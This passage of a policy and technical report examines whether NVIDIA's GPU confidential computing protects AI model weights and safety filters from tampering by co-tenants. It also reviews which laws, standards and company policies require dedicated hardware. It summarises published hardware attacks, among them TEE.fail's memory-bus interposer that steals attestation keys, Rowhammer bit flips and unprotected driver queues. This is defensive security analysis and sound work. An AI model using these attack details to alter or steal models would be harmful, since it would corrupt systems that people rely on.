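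The verifier traces the GPU's certificates back to NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked them. It then compares the fingerprints with the correct values NVIDIA publishes for each release. Intel considers checking the host processor and the GPU together more secure than checking the GPU alone, because the VM controls the GPU and everything sent to it.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the key service checks the verifier's result and the requester's identity, then sends the key to the VM over a secure channel. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory, sends them to the GPU and starts accepting requests. When the VM shuts down, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory.

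### What do Hopper and Blackwell encrypt?

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| The VM's part of host memory | Encrypted by the host processor | Encrypted by the host processor |
| Link between host and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, but closed to the host | Closed to the host; accounts differ on encryption |
| NVLink between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
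| Network between servers | Left to the tenant's own software | Left to the tenant's own software |

The GPU cannot read the VM's encrypted memory directly, so the driver puts a separately encrypted copy of the data in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary host memory from which the GPU reads it. Anyone who controls the host can read the buffer but finds only encrypted data. Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt the link in hardware and skip the buffer, if the host processor supports this.

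On the H100, the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory while the model runs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain that the GPU could not compute with encrypted weights. NVIDIA relies on access controls to keep the host out, and on the difficulty of tapping high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside the chip's package.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the B200 keeps data encrypted in GPU memory too, but the paper tests only speed, not security. The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7, which is easier to tap than HBM, and it is unclear whether NVIDIA encrypts the card's memory.

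The clearest difference between Hopper and Blackwell is that Blackwell encrypts the NVLink traffic between GPUs. Hopper's multi-GPU mode gives all eight GPUs in a server to one VM and leaves that traffic unencrypted. No other customer uses the links while the VM has the GPUs, but someone who tapped them could read the data.

When a model runs across several servers, the network traffic between them still needs separate protection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises one protected domain across the 72 GPUs of its next-generation Vera Rubin rack, which would reduce this need.

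### Can several tenants use it on one GPU?

NVIDIA's original white paper on confidential computing included a use case in which several tenants share one GPU, each in a protected partition created by Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Gu, Levine and colleagues tested MIG's isolation on the H100, but they could not test it with confidential mode because NVIDIA had not released a driver that combined the two.

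A user on NVIDIA's developer forum pointed out in *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU* that the newer white paper no longer seems to include the case of several tenants sharing one GPU. The only person who replied thought the hardware might support it but had not tried. The security company Census Labs also found MIG unavailable in confidential VMs on Google Cloud.

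The modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe assign one or more whole GPUs to one VM. For confidential containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires all the GPUs on a host to go to a single VM, so a server with eight GPUs has only one GPU customer. Not every design has this requirement, since Gu, Valdez and colleagues gave a confidential VM one GPU out of eight.

Confidential computing therefore supplements a dedicated GPU but does not replace one. A customer who rents an eighth of an L4 or a sixth of an A10 cannot use it, because NVIDIA does not list either card among the GPUs for confidential containers. The RTX PRO 6000 does support it, but a customer renting an eighth of one would have to rent the whole card.

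### Which kinds of tampering does it stop?

Encryption alone would keep the weights secret but would not protect them from tampering. An intruder on the host could change one bit of an encrypted weight in the bounce buffer. The intruder could not choose the new value without the key, but the GPU would still decrypt the data into a wrong number and use it.

NVIDIA uses AES-GCM, an encryption method that adds a tag to each message, to detect tampering with data sent to the GPU. Only someone with the key can calculate the right tag for a given message. The GPU recalculates the tag when the message arrives and reports an error if the two tags don't match.

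The intruder might instead record a valid message and send it again later. Both sides count their messages and use the count in the encryption, so a copy of message 7 fails the check when the GPU is due to receive message 8.

These measures should protect a model from a neighbour who escapes from a container and takes over the host's operating system and hypervisor. The neighbour still could not read or rewrite the confidential VM's memory. This is safer than an ordinary VM with its own GPU, where whoever controls the hypervisor also controls the VM.

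Confidential computing protects a VM from the outside but does not separate the programs inside it. It therefore does not protect a model from a neighbour whose container runs in the same VM, an arrangement Nanos and colleagues found at some neoclouds.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes several other dangers:

- a malicious VM image from the model provider
- vulnerable serving software inside the VM
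- an application that records users' data in its own logs
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service
- side channels and physical attacks
- denial of service

The provider can still switch off the server, cut its network connection or refuse to start the VM. This is most serious for a service that keeps running when its safety filter is unavailable.

In the white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic physical attacks" among the threats the design addresses and exclude only sophisticated ones, but the threat model excludes physical attacks without distinguishing basic from sophisticated. A buyer who depends on this protection should find out which description applies.

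A model's replies also need protection after they leave the confidential VM. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access unencrypted prompts, responses or weights to be inside the attested boundary. If an operator left a shared queue like the one Wiz reached at Replicate outside that boundary, an intruder could alter a reply without accessing the VM.

### What have outside researchers found?

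Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University examined the H100 as an attacker who controls the host would see it. They recorded traffic between a confidential VM and its GPU and looked for anything left unprotected.

The researchers first read every address in the 16 MB region through which a host normally controls the GPU. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the addresses returned a nonzero value. Only 0.02% did in confidential mode, which shows that the GPU hides nearly all its controls in that mode. NVIDIA does not explain what most of the remaining 1,042 addresses do.

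The researchers then identified six routes by which data travels between the VM and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the driver encrypts the commands but not the queue information around them. An attacker on the host can see when the VM sends commands, and might be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them by changing the markers for the next message. The researchers call this a partial loss of integrity, but do not show that it could change a model's answers.

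The driver sends commands to wipe GPU memory by another route. It signs these commands, so an attacker cannot change them undetected, but the signal that the GPU has finished is unprotected. An attacker who faked this signal might make the driver treat memory as clean before the GPU had wiped it.

The route for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on GPUs, matters most to a model's owner because it carries the weights and the model's code. The researchers could not determine how well NVIDIA protects this route because the software is closed-source. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed queue information.

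Census Labs tested early-access machines on Google Cloud with H100 GPUs and Intel processors. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but the researchers could not independently verify the closed firmware that the whole chain of trust depends on. A customer who stops trusting the cloud provider therefore has to place more trust in NVIDIA and in Intel or AMD.

Flaws in the host processor also put the GPU at risk, because an attacker who gets into the confidential VM controls everything it sends to the GPU. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP. Gu, Valdez and colleagues cite many later attacks on Intel's and AMD's designs, which the two companies have to counter with firmware updates.

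Attestation can reveal a missing update only if the verifier's list of acceptable versions is current. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022, machines with known flaws in SGX, an older Intel technology, still counted as trusted months after the flaws became public.

### TEE.fail

The most serious published attack on these systems, *TEE.fail*, targets the host's DDR5 memory rather than the GPU. Jalen Chuang, Alex Seto and colleagues, who presented it in October 2025, placed a small device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data that passed through. They bought the equipment second-hand for less than $1,000.

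The recordings are useful because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory location into the same pattern. A secret value that can only be 0 or 1 therefore produces only two patterns there. An attacker who learns which pattern stands for which value can recognise both from then on. Intel (2025) describes this mapping as a dictionary that translates encrypted data back into the original.

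The researchers used this to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation evidence, even on machines whose attestation status was fully up to date. They could then run GPU work outside the protected environment and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. A customer would receive valid evidence and release the key to the weights, which would let the attacker read or alter the model.

According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), an attacker with physical access must also compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the attack then takes three minutes. A co-tenant who rents a GPU over the internet cannot do this, because the attack requires fitting a device to the server. The threat comes from a dishonest provider, an employee with access to the machines or someone who breaks into the building, so renting the whole host would not remove it.

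AMD and Intel both declined to treat the attack as a flaw in their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix because the company considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP, and Intel gave the same reason.

NVIDIA is in a more awkward position. Two months before the attack became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed as one of NVIDIA's goals that devices fitted to DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". The host processor did not meet that goal, but NVIDIA's attestation still passed.

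### Would it stop Rowhammer on a GPU?

Nobody appears to have tested whether confidential computing stops Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory. The five research teams that tried these attacks produced bit flips only on Ampere cards, and NVIDIA introduced confidential mode one generation later. Lin and colleagues found no flips on newer cards such as the L4 and RTX 4090, but those cards are not on NVIDIA's list for confidential containers.

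Confidential computing on an H100 offers little direct protection against a bit flip in GPU memory. The AES-GCM tag reveals changes to data on its way to the GPU, but the GPU checks and removes the tag before storing the model's weights. If a bit flipped after that, the model would use the wrong weight. Encryption doesn't reveal arithmetic faults either, because the GPU encrypts wrong results in the same way as correct ones.

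The indirect protection is stronger, because confidential mode reserves the GPU for one VM. Any dedicated GPU gives the same protection, even without encryption. Reserving the GPU does not help an owner who installs a hostile package in the VM or lets several clients run code there.

### How much does it slow a model down?

A well-configured language model runs a few per cent slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid compared runs with and without it on one server with eight B200 GPUs, and NVIDIA published a similar comparison for the B300 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

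| Workload | GPUs | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software | 1 B200 | 35–39% |
| One GPU, with software fixes | 1 B200 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights | 4 B200s | About 1.5% |
| The same model | 8 B200s | 2.8–3.6% |
| Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights | B300s | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA's headline figure for confidential computing is 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 throughput measurements reached that level, and the average loss was 3.9%. NVIDIA sells the technology, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so all three have reason to prefer low figures for performance loss. But they publish their software versions and settings, so others can repeat the tests.

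Most of the slowdown from confidential mode on a single GPU comes from sending it instructions. Asad and Grunseid found that the calculations themselves ran at full speed, but starting one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 in ordinary mode, because the driver has to encrypt each command. In a test that imitated a language model with 181 pieces of work per step, a step took 2.6 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 6.4 in confidential mode. When they combined the pieces into one, a step took 2.5 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 2.6 in confidential mode.

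When several GPUs work together, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them slows the work further, and the slowdown grows with the amount of traffic. This is why MiniMax-M2.7 lost less speed on four GPUs than on eight, and why the loss is higher for training, in which the GPUs constantly exchange results.

Confidential mode also disables the performance counters that developers use to find slow code, because an attacker could use them to observe the model. It reserves 700 MB of memory on a B200, less than 0.5% of the total.

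For a small safety filter, the slowdown matters less than having to use a whole GPU. A filter that fits in 12 GB would leave seven-eighths of an RTX PRO 6000's memory unused unless the filter's owner had other work for the card. A frontier model already fills its GPUs, so it would only be slowed by a few per cent.

### Who offers it?

*PipeLLM* (2024) notes that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell confidential VMs, and Census Labs tested Google machines that combine them with H100 GPUs. Organisations can also build their own confidential systems. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested design that uses RTX PRO 6000 cards in Dell servers with AMD processors. Software from Fortanix, a security company, handles attestation and releases the model key.

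Some buyers of confidential computing want protection from each other more than from other tenants on the same hardware. A developer may want to install a private model in a hospital's own data centre without letting the hospital copy the weights, while the hospital wants to keep its patients' records from the developer. NVIDIA presents this as a main use of confidential containers.

NVIDIA also recommends confidential computing to AI laboratories that already rent dedicated hosts. Dedicated hardware keeps other customers off the machine, and confidential computing adds protection against the provider. In the arrangement NVIDIA describes, the laboratory controls all the software on the host and has to trust its own administrators, but not the owner of the infrastructure.

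### What does attestation prove about a model?

Attestation can prove to a model's owner that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA device running approved firmware in confidential mode, and that the VM started from an approved image. This proof is unreliable if someone has stolen the signing keys, as happened in the TEE.fail attack.

Confidential computing does not prove anything about the quality of the model. If a medical model learned a wrong dose in training, it will recommend that dose even on attested hardware. If someone altered the model before the owner encrypted it, the altered model will run there too.

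The GPU's report does not identify the model either, because its fingerprints cover firmware and settings, not weights. The owner can put a fingerprint of the weights in the VM image, with a program that loads only weights that match it. Attestation of the image then also shows which weights the VM was built to load. A hospital could use this to confirm that it is getting the version it tested, not a cheaper or older one.

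NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the serving software an hour later and changes a weight, the original report remains valid. Repeating attestation would not reveal the change, because the approved firmware, settings and VM start-up image would all be unchanged. To detect the change, the owner would need a checksum of the weights or a test with known answers. Running the check in a separate confidential VM would keep it out of reach of both that intruder and anyone who controls the host.

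## What do laws, standards and company commitments require?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on frontier models mentions hardware shared between tenants or requires a model to run on dedicated hardware. Both laws cover tampering as well as theft. The EU's Code of Practice contains much more detailed security measures, but they deal mainly with theft. The US Defense Department has the most precise rules on sharing, but it wrote them for government data in general, not for AI models.

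### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's high-risk category covers stand-alone systems for certain sensitive uses, listed in Annex III, and systems built into regulated products, covered by Annex I. The Act's *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties "to alter their use, outputs or performance".

That wording covers a neighbour who flips a bit in a model's weights or rewrites a reply in a shared queue. Article 15 then lists AI-specific attacks that developers should guard against where appropriate: poisoned training data, poisoned components used in training, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The list does not include changing a finished model in memory, so a developer who worked only from the list could overlook that attack, even though the general requirement applies to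 it.

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in the environment where they operate. This would cover silent data corruption that no attacker caused. The article lists redundancy and backup plans as possible measures, which could include comparing a model's replies with those of a trusted copy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models.

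These duties fall on the company that develops the AI system, not on the cloud provider that hosts it. A developer that rents part of a GPU would have to find out for itself how well the provider separates tenants.

Article 15 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products.

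### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Their developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The article doesn't define "adequate", mention shared hardware, or distinguish tampering from theft.

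This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the July 2026 amendments did not postpone it. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

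The *Code of Practice* (2025), in Zacherl's copy of the final text, requires signatories to protect their models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. They must plan for insiders and for outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. These outside groups have no existing access to the developer's organisation, which would also be true of a hostile co-tenant. Such a group could afford to rent a graphics card for a week, which is long enough for the strongest Rowhammer attack with error correction (ECC) on.

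Several of the Code's measures would also help against tampering. Signatories must install software updates regularly, which would fix known vulnerabilities such as those in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. They must keep a register of every device that stores the model's weights and restrict physical access to the data centre. While a model is running, they should use confidential computing "as appropriate". On NVIDIA's current products, confidential computing would also give them a whole GPU to themselves.

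Other measures help only against theft. For example, the Code suggests limiting the output rate of interfaces with access to the weights. This slows down someone copying hundreds of gigabytes, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can ruin a model by changing a single bit.

The Code addresses sabotage directly in one place, under insider threats. The aim there is to reduce the risk of sabotage to "model training and use", but the only measure listed is to check training data for signs of tampering. This check would not reveal a weight or library that someone altered after training.

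The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is freely available for download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but less so for tampering, because an altered model can harm the people who rely on it whether or not its original weights are public.

Safety filters are another gap in these rules. The Code lists filters among the ways to make a model safe and requires signatories to assess whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted such safeguards. But its detailed measures for protecting weights cover the general-purpose model, not a filter that runs as a small separate classifier. A company that builds a product on someone else's model and rents a fraction of a GPU for its own filter may have no specific duty under either Article 15 or Article 55.

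### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification as well as transfer.

The law therefore covers tampering more directly than the Code does, but it sets no minimum standard. A company could satisfy this provision with weak protection as long as it described that protection honestly and kept to it. The provision also covers only weights, so its wording would not cover the changed library instruction in GPUBreach.

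Companies must also report certain incidents to the state, including unauthorised changes to a model's weights that cause death or injury. Companies can only report changes they notice, and the law does not require the checksums or known-answer tests that would reveal them.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The amended act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

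### NIST's security controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Federal agencies must apply controls from it to their systems. Cloud providers that want to serve those agencies usually go through FedRAMP, a government approval programme whose *Rev5 Control Guidance* uses the catalogue's current edition.

One NIST control, SC-4, requires a system to prevent unauthorised and unintended transfer of information through shared resources. This covers leftover data, as in LeftoverLocals, but NIST's explanation excludes covert channels. SC-4 protects only confidentiality. Another control, SI-7, requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, which could include a model's weights.

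Neither control requires dedicated hardware. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays that would adapt the catalogue to uses such as generative AI, AI agents and AI development. Overlays help an organisation choose and adjust controls, but they do not by themselves bind private companies.

Individual agencies add their own requirements. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, cites sharing between tenants as a reason to consider logical as well as physical boundaries. Its *IS 0100 Cloud Security Requirements* lists logical separation between computing resources as one way to prevent unauthorised access.

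### Medical devices, machinery and vehicles

Rules for physical products can also apply to a model in a data centre if the product depends on it. Since 2023, makers of connected medical devices in the United States have had to provide reasonable assurance that the device and "related systems" are secure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) includes integrity among its security objectives, so a maker should consider tampering with a hosted model as well as the device. The law does not specify how the maker's cloud provider must separate tenants.

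*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed machinery from the AI Act's full high-risk regime. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into machinery law. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the medical-device rules and change the list of product laws in Annex I of the AI Act. The legal route through which Article 15 covers a hospital's model could therefore change before the article applies.

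Cars come under separate EU approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks and lists attacks on the servers that support vehicles on the road among those risks. These servers would include one running a model for the vehicle, but the regulation has no rule on dedicated hardware.

### RAND's security levels

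The best-known voluntary security scale comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define five levels of security by the strongest attacker each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand those states' highest-priority operations.

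The levels measure protection against theft. A developer at level 4 would probably also be hard to sabotage, because theft and sabotage require breaking into many of the same systems. But the scale doesn't directly measure how quickly the developer would notice an altered weight.

RAND's scale has influenced public rules. The Code of Practice describes an outside group of ten professionals that closely matches the attacker RAND uses to define level 3, and it names RAND's report as guidance that signatories can compare themselves with.

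Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a later group, has been working out how a developer could reach that level.

### What have the AI companies promised?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish policies that call for stronger security as models become more capable. They revise these policies often, and the details here come from the 2025 versions.

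Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic does not commit to stopping the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. It also committed to documenting how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This commitment is relevant to rented hardware, but it does not specify whether the partner may put other tenants nearby.

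OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires stronger security controls once a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends about level 2 on RAND's scale for several dangerous capabilities and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry as well as for Google.

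A company's policy binds only that company, which can change it. SB 53 gives some of these policies legal force, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Companies also appear to do more to avoid sharing accelerators than their written commitments require, since SemiAnalysis reports that frontier laboratories rent whole dedicated clusters from neoclouds.

### The Defense Department's Impact Levels

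The US Defense Department sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the department's information-technology agency, DISA, sets the rules for each level. A clause in defence contracts binds cloud contractors to the guide, according to PubKGroup.

| Impact Level | Information | Separation from other tenants |
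|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity | No additional department requirement beyond FedRAMP Moderate |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified | Strong virtual separation |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems | Physical from non-federal tenants; logical among federal ones |
| 6 | Classified up to SECRET | As at Level 5, in a closed environment at an approved site |

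Logical separation, which DISA also calls virtual separation, means that software separates tenants who share physical equipment. At Level 4, a provider must show that it does this with encryption, access rules or both. It must stop one tenant from reaching another's data, virtual network or VMs on the same hardware, and its monitoring must detect attempts to do so.

Physical separation requires different equipment. DISA defines a cloud service's infrastructure as its servers, its storage, the network that connects them and the systems the provider uses to manage them. Under this definition, neither a separate GPU in a shared host nor a separate host on a shared network would be enough. The infrastructure includes the building only at Level 6.

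DISA gives two reasons for caution. The first is that flaws in virtualisation, management systems and other interfaces could let outsiders or the provider's own administrators into the department's systems. The second is that police seizing a private customer's data might also take storage that held the department's data. Levels 5 and 6 both assume that a loss of integrity would be as serious as a loss of confidentiality, so the rules are meant to guard against tampering as well as leaks.

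"Dedicated" has a broader meaning here than in most cloud contracts, and can include equipment reserved for a group of customers, such as all federal agencies. Suppose the Army runs a model at Level 5 on a GPU in a federal cloud. A private company could not use the same servers, but another agency's program could run on the same GPU with only logical separation. The rule would therefore keep out a criminal with a rented account, but it would not protect the Army's model from a malicious software package that another agency had installed by mistake.

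The guide is not entirely consistent about Level 5. An introductory passage permits logical separation from "other non-DOD unclassified cloud infrastructure" at Levels 2, 4 and 5. A later, more specific rule requires physical separation from the public and from state and local governments at Level 5. The two would be consistent if "non-DOD" meant only other federal agencies, but DISA does not define it that way.

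DISA said in January 2025 that it was reviewing the Level 5 rules with the National Security Agency. It published a newer edition on 30 June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) describes that edition's changes as limited. It discusses new requirements for staff and facilities, but no change to how tenants are separated.

Providers could once host Level 5 work inside a Level 4 service if they gave it physically separate computing and storage. InfusionPoints (2024) found that an earlier revision of the guide no longer listed this as acceptable.

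### How a cloud provider meets Level 5

Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) in Azure Government* explains that some regions serve only the Defense Department, which satisfies the separation rule without further steps. The department can also use Microsoft's other government regions, which it shares with state, local and tribal governments, but some services there need extra settings to isolate the department's computing and storage.

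For computing, the extra step may be a dedicated host, which Kelbley (2022) suggests in *Gov Topics* for virtual desktops. Azure's dedicated hosts still share a network and storage systems with other hosts. Knox Systems' *What Is Azure Government Cloud?* reports that DISA accepted logical separation by encryption, using keys the customer manages in special hardware. Physical separation in these regions therefore seems to apply mainly to the servers, which is less than the guide's definition of infrastructure suggests. Encryption would protect a model's stored weights from being read, but not the working copy in GPU memory.

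Under DISA's rules, the department also approves each cloud service individually, rather than the company that sells it. A provider must disclose any other cloud services it uses and take contractual responsibility for them. An inference provider that rents neocloud hardware would therefore have to tell the department whose machines it uses, though its commercial customers may never find out.

The guide allows part of a commercial data centre to count as the department's own premises, but the equipment must stand in a separate cage, room or set of locked cabinets, with controlled entry, cameras and an intrusion alarm. These measures would make it harder to fit a device to a server's memory, as in the TEE.fail attack. Level 6 is stricter and requires a closed environment for processing, storage and management, which only providers under federal contract may offer.

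### AWS's former rule for health data

AWS once required customers who signed its contract for handling US health data to process that data on Dedicated Instances or Dedicated Hosts, which keep other customers' VMs off the same server. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects patients' records, does not itself require dedicated hardware. Its security rule covers improper alteration of records as well as disclosure.

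AWS dropped the condition in 2017. Friedman writes in *AWS HIPAA Program Update* that many customers and partners had asked for the change and "we listened". Neither notice gives a security test, a new protection or a change in the law as a reason.

Friedman, who worked for AWS, says customers could now use every type of VM for health data, including burstable VMs and discounted spare capacity, and could choose smaller VMs for small programs. Those who had kept a separate private network for dedicated machines could merge it with their main one. He advised customers to keep using private networks after they moved to shared servers.

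Shortly after the decision, in January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, serious flaws that could let one program read another's data on the same processor. AWS did not bring the condition back. By then it was introducing new servers with the Nitro System, which gives most VMs their own processor cores.

The old condition protected records, not AI models, but it shows that a cloud provider can require dedicated hosts by contract even if no law requires them, and can drop the requirement just as easily when customers object.

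### What each text requires

| Text | Shared hardware | Tampering or theft | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not mentioned | Both | Developers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not mentioned | "Adequate" cybersecurity, without distinguishing them | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force |
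| EU Code of Practice, security measures | Not mentioned; confidential computing "as appropriate" | Mainly theft | Companies that sign | In use, voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Not mentioned | Both, for unreleased weights | Large frontier developers | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Follows California closely | Follows California closely | Large frontier developers | Applies from January 2027 |
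| NIST SP 800-53 | SC-4 covers leaks through shared resources | Both, in separate controls | Federal agencies and their cloud providers | In force |
| US medical-device law | No rule on tenancy | Both | Makers of connected devices | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | No rule on tenancy | Both | Car makers, where countries apply it | In force |
| RAND's security levels | Levels depend on the attacker, not on tenancy | Theft | Nobody | Voluntary guidance |
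| AI companies' policies (2025 versions) | Anthropic covers partners' environments in general terms | Mainly theft | Each company | Voluntary, with some legal force through SB 53 |
| Defense Department, Impact Levels 5 and 6 | Physical separation from non-federal tenants | Both | Cloud providers under defence contracts | In force |
| AWS's health-data condition | Dedicated host | Written for health records, not models | AWS customers handling US health data | Dropped in 2017 |

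## Should some models have to run on dedicated hardware?

Requiring dedicated hardware would affect small models most, because the largest ones generally run on it already. It would also cost the owners of small models the most. A safety filter that needs one-seventh of a GPU might cost seven times as much to run on a whole one. The requirement would also need another rule about which programs may run beside the model, because hostile code can arrive inside the owner's own software.

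### Five options

Lawmakers could add no specific rule and leave owners to decide, subject to general duties such as those in the EU's AI Act.

They could instead require owners to show that the separation is adequate by documenting what equipment the model shares, with whom, and why an attack from that equipment is unlikely to succeed. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards body, that lists "AI accelerator resource isolation" among its core security services. The phrase doesn't specify how to achieve that isolation. In the United States, NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) describes threats that will shape later guidelines. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, these include threats between tenants.

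A stricter option is to ban sharing a GPU with outsiders who can run their own code on it. A ban on sharing with any outsider would also cover every public chatbot, whose users share a model server but only send it text.

ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, already recommends something similar. Its *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* advises organisations to dedicate physical GPUs to the AI system, though several models may share a GPU if they have the same sensitivity and security requirements. This is stricter than a ban on sharing with outsiders, because it would also stop a hospital's diagnostic model from sharing a GPU with the hospital's own billing software. However, the advice is not binding, and ANSSI's reason for it is the risk of data leaks.

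The last two options are a dedicated host and a dedicated cluster with its own network. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further for the most sensitive frontier models, and would keep their weights in "Weight Enclaves", separate areas within a network that has no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, which works with AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip makers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

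| Option | Model in medicine or vehicles | Monitor or filter | Frontier general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specific rule | General duties on the developer | Often no specific duty | General duties; laboratories already rent whole clusters |
| Duty to show adequate separation | Could become part of the developer's existing safety evidence | Hard for a small owner, who depends on the provider for information | Little extra work |
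| No outsiders' code on the same GPU | Stops hammering by strangers; costly if the model is small | Same | Almost no change, because the model fills its GPUs |
| Dedicated host | Also stops strangers who escape from containers; very costly for one small model | Same, unless it shares a host with the model it guards | Little change |
| Dedicated cluster and network | Out of proportion for a model on one GPU | Practical only inside the main model's cluster | Also protects traffic between servers; already common for training |

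No option in the table protects a model from the provider's own management systems, or from a shared queue outside the cluster.

### The case for a requirement

Hardware flaws last a long time. According to The Next Web, the memory that would fully solve the Rowhammer problem belongs to future products. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in accelerators take years to develop, so buyers have to press for them while the chips are being designed. Model owners who wait for better chips will be using the current ones for years, but they can stop sharing them now.

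Recommended defences have also failed quickly. In July 2025, NVIDIA told customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). Less than ten months later, Lin and colleagues reported to the company that GPUThor could bypass it. An inspector who approved a shared RTX A6000 because ECC was on would have been proved wrong within a year, without any change to the machine. A ban on sharing the GPU would still have kept strangers from hammering its memory.

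This record is stronger evidence against relying on ECC in workstation cards than against every way of separating users who share a GPU. Nobody has altered a neighbour's data across Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions, but nobody has thoroughly tested those partitions with Rowhammer either.

A rule requiring dedicated hardware is also easier to apply than one requiring a strong enough partition between customers. An inspector can check whether any other customer's program can run on a given GPU, but would need details of NVIDIA's design that the company does not publish to judge whether a partition is strong enough.

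Several researchers and companies favour separation. The Next Web reports that the GPUThor researchers advise against sharing a physical GPU between tenants who don't trust one another. The cloud provider Fly.io gave untrusted users whole GPUs by pass-through and rejected MIG and virtual GPUs, according to Conference Intel's *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io*. Nanos and colleagues call it a "bad design" to rely on containers or virtual machines (VMs) alone to separate tenants on shared hardware.

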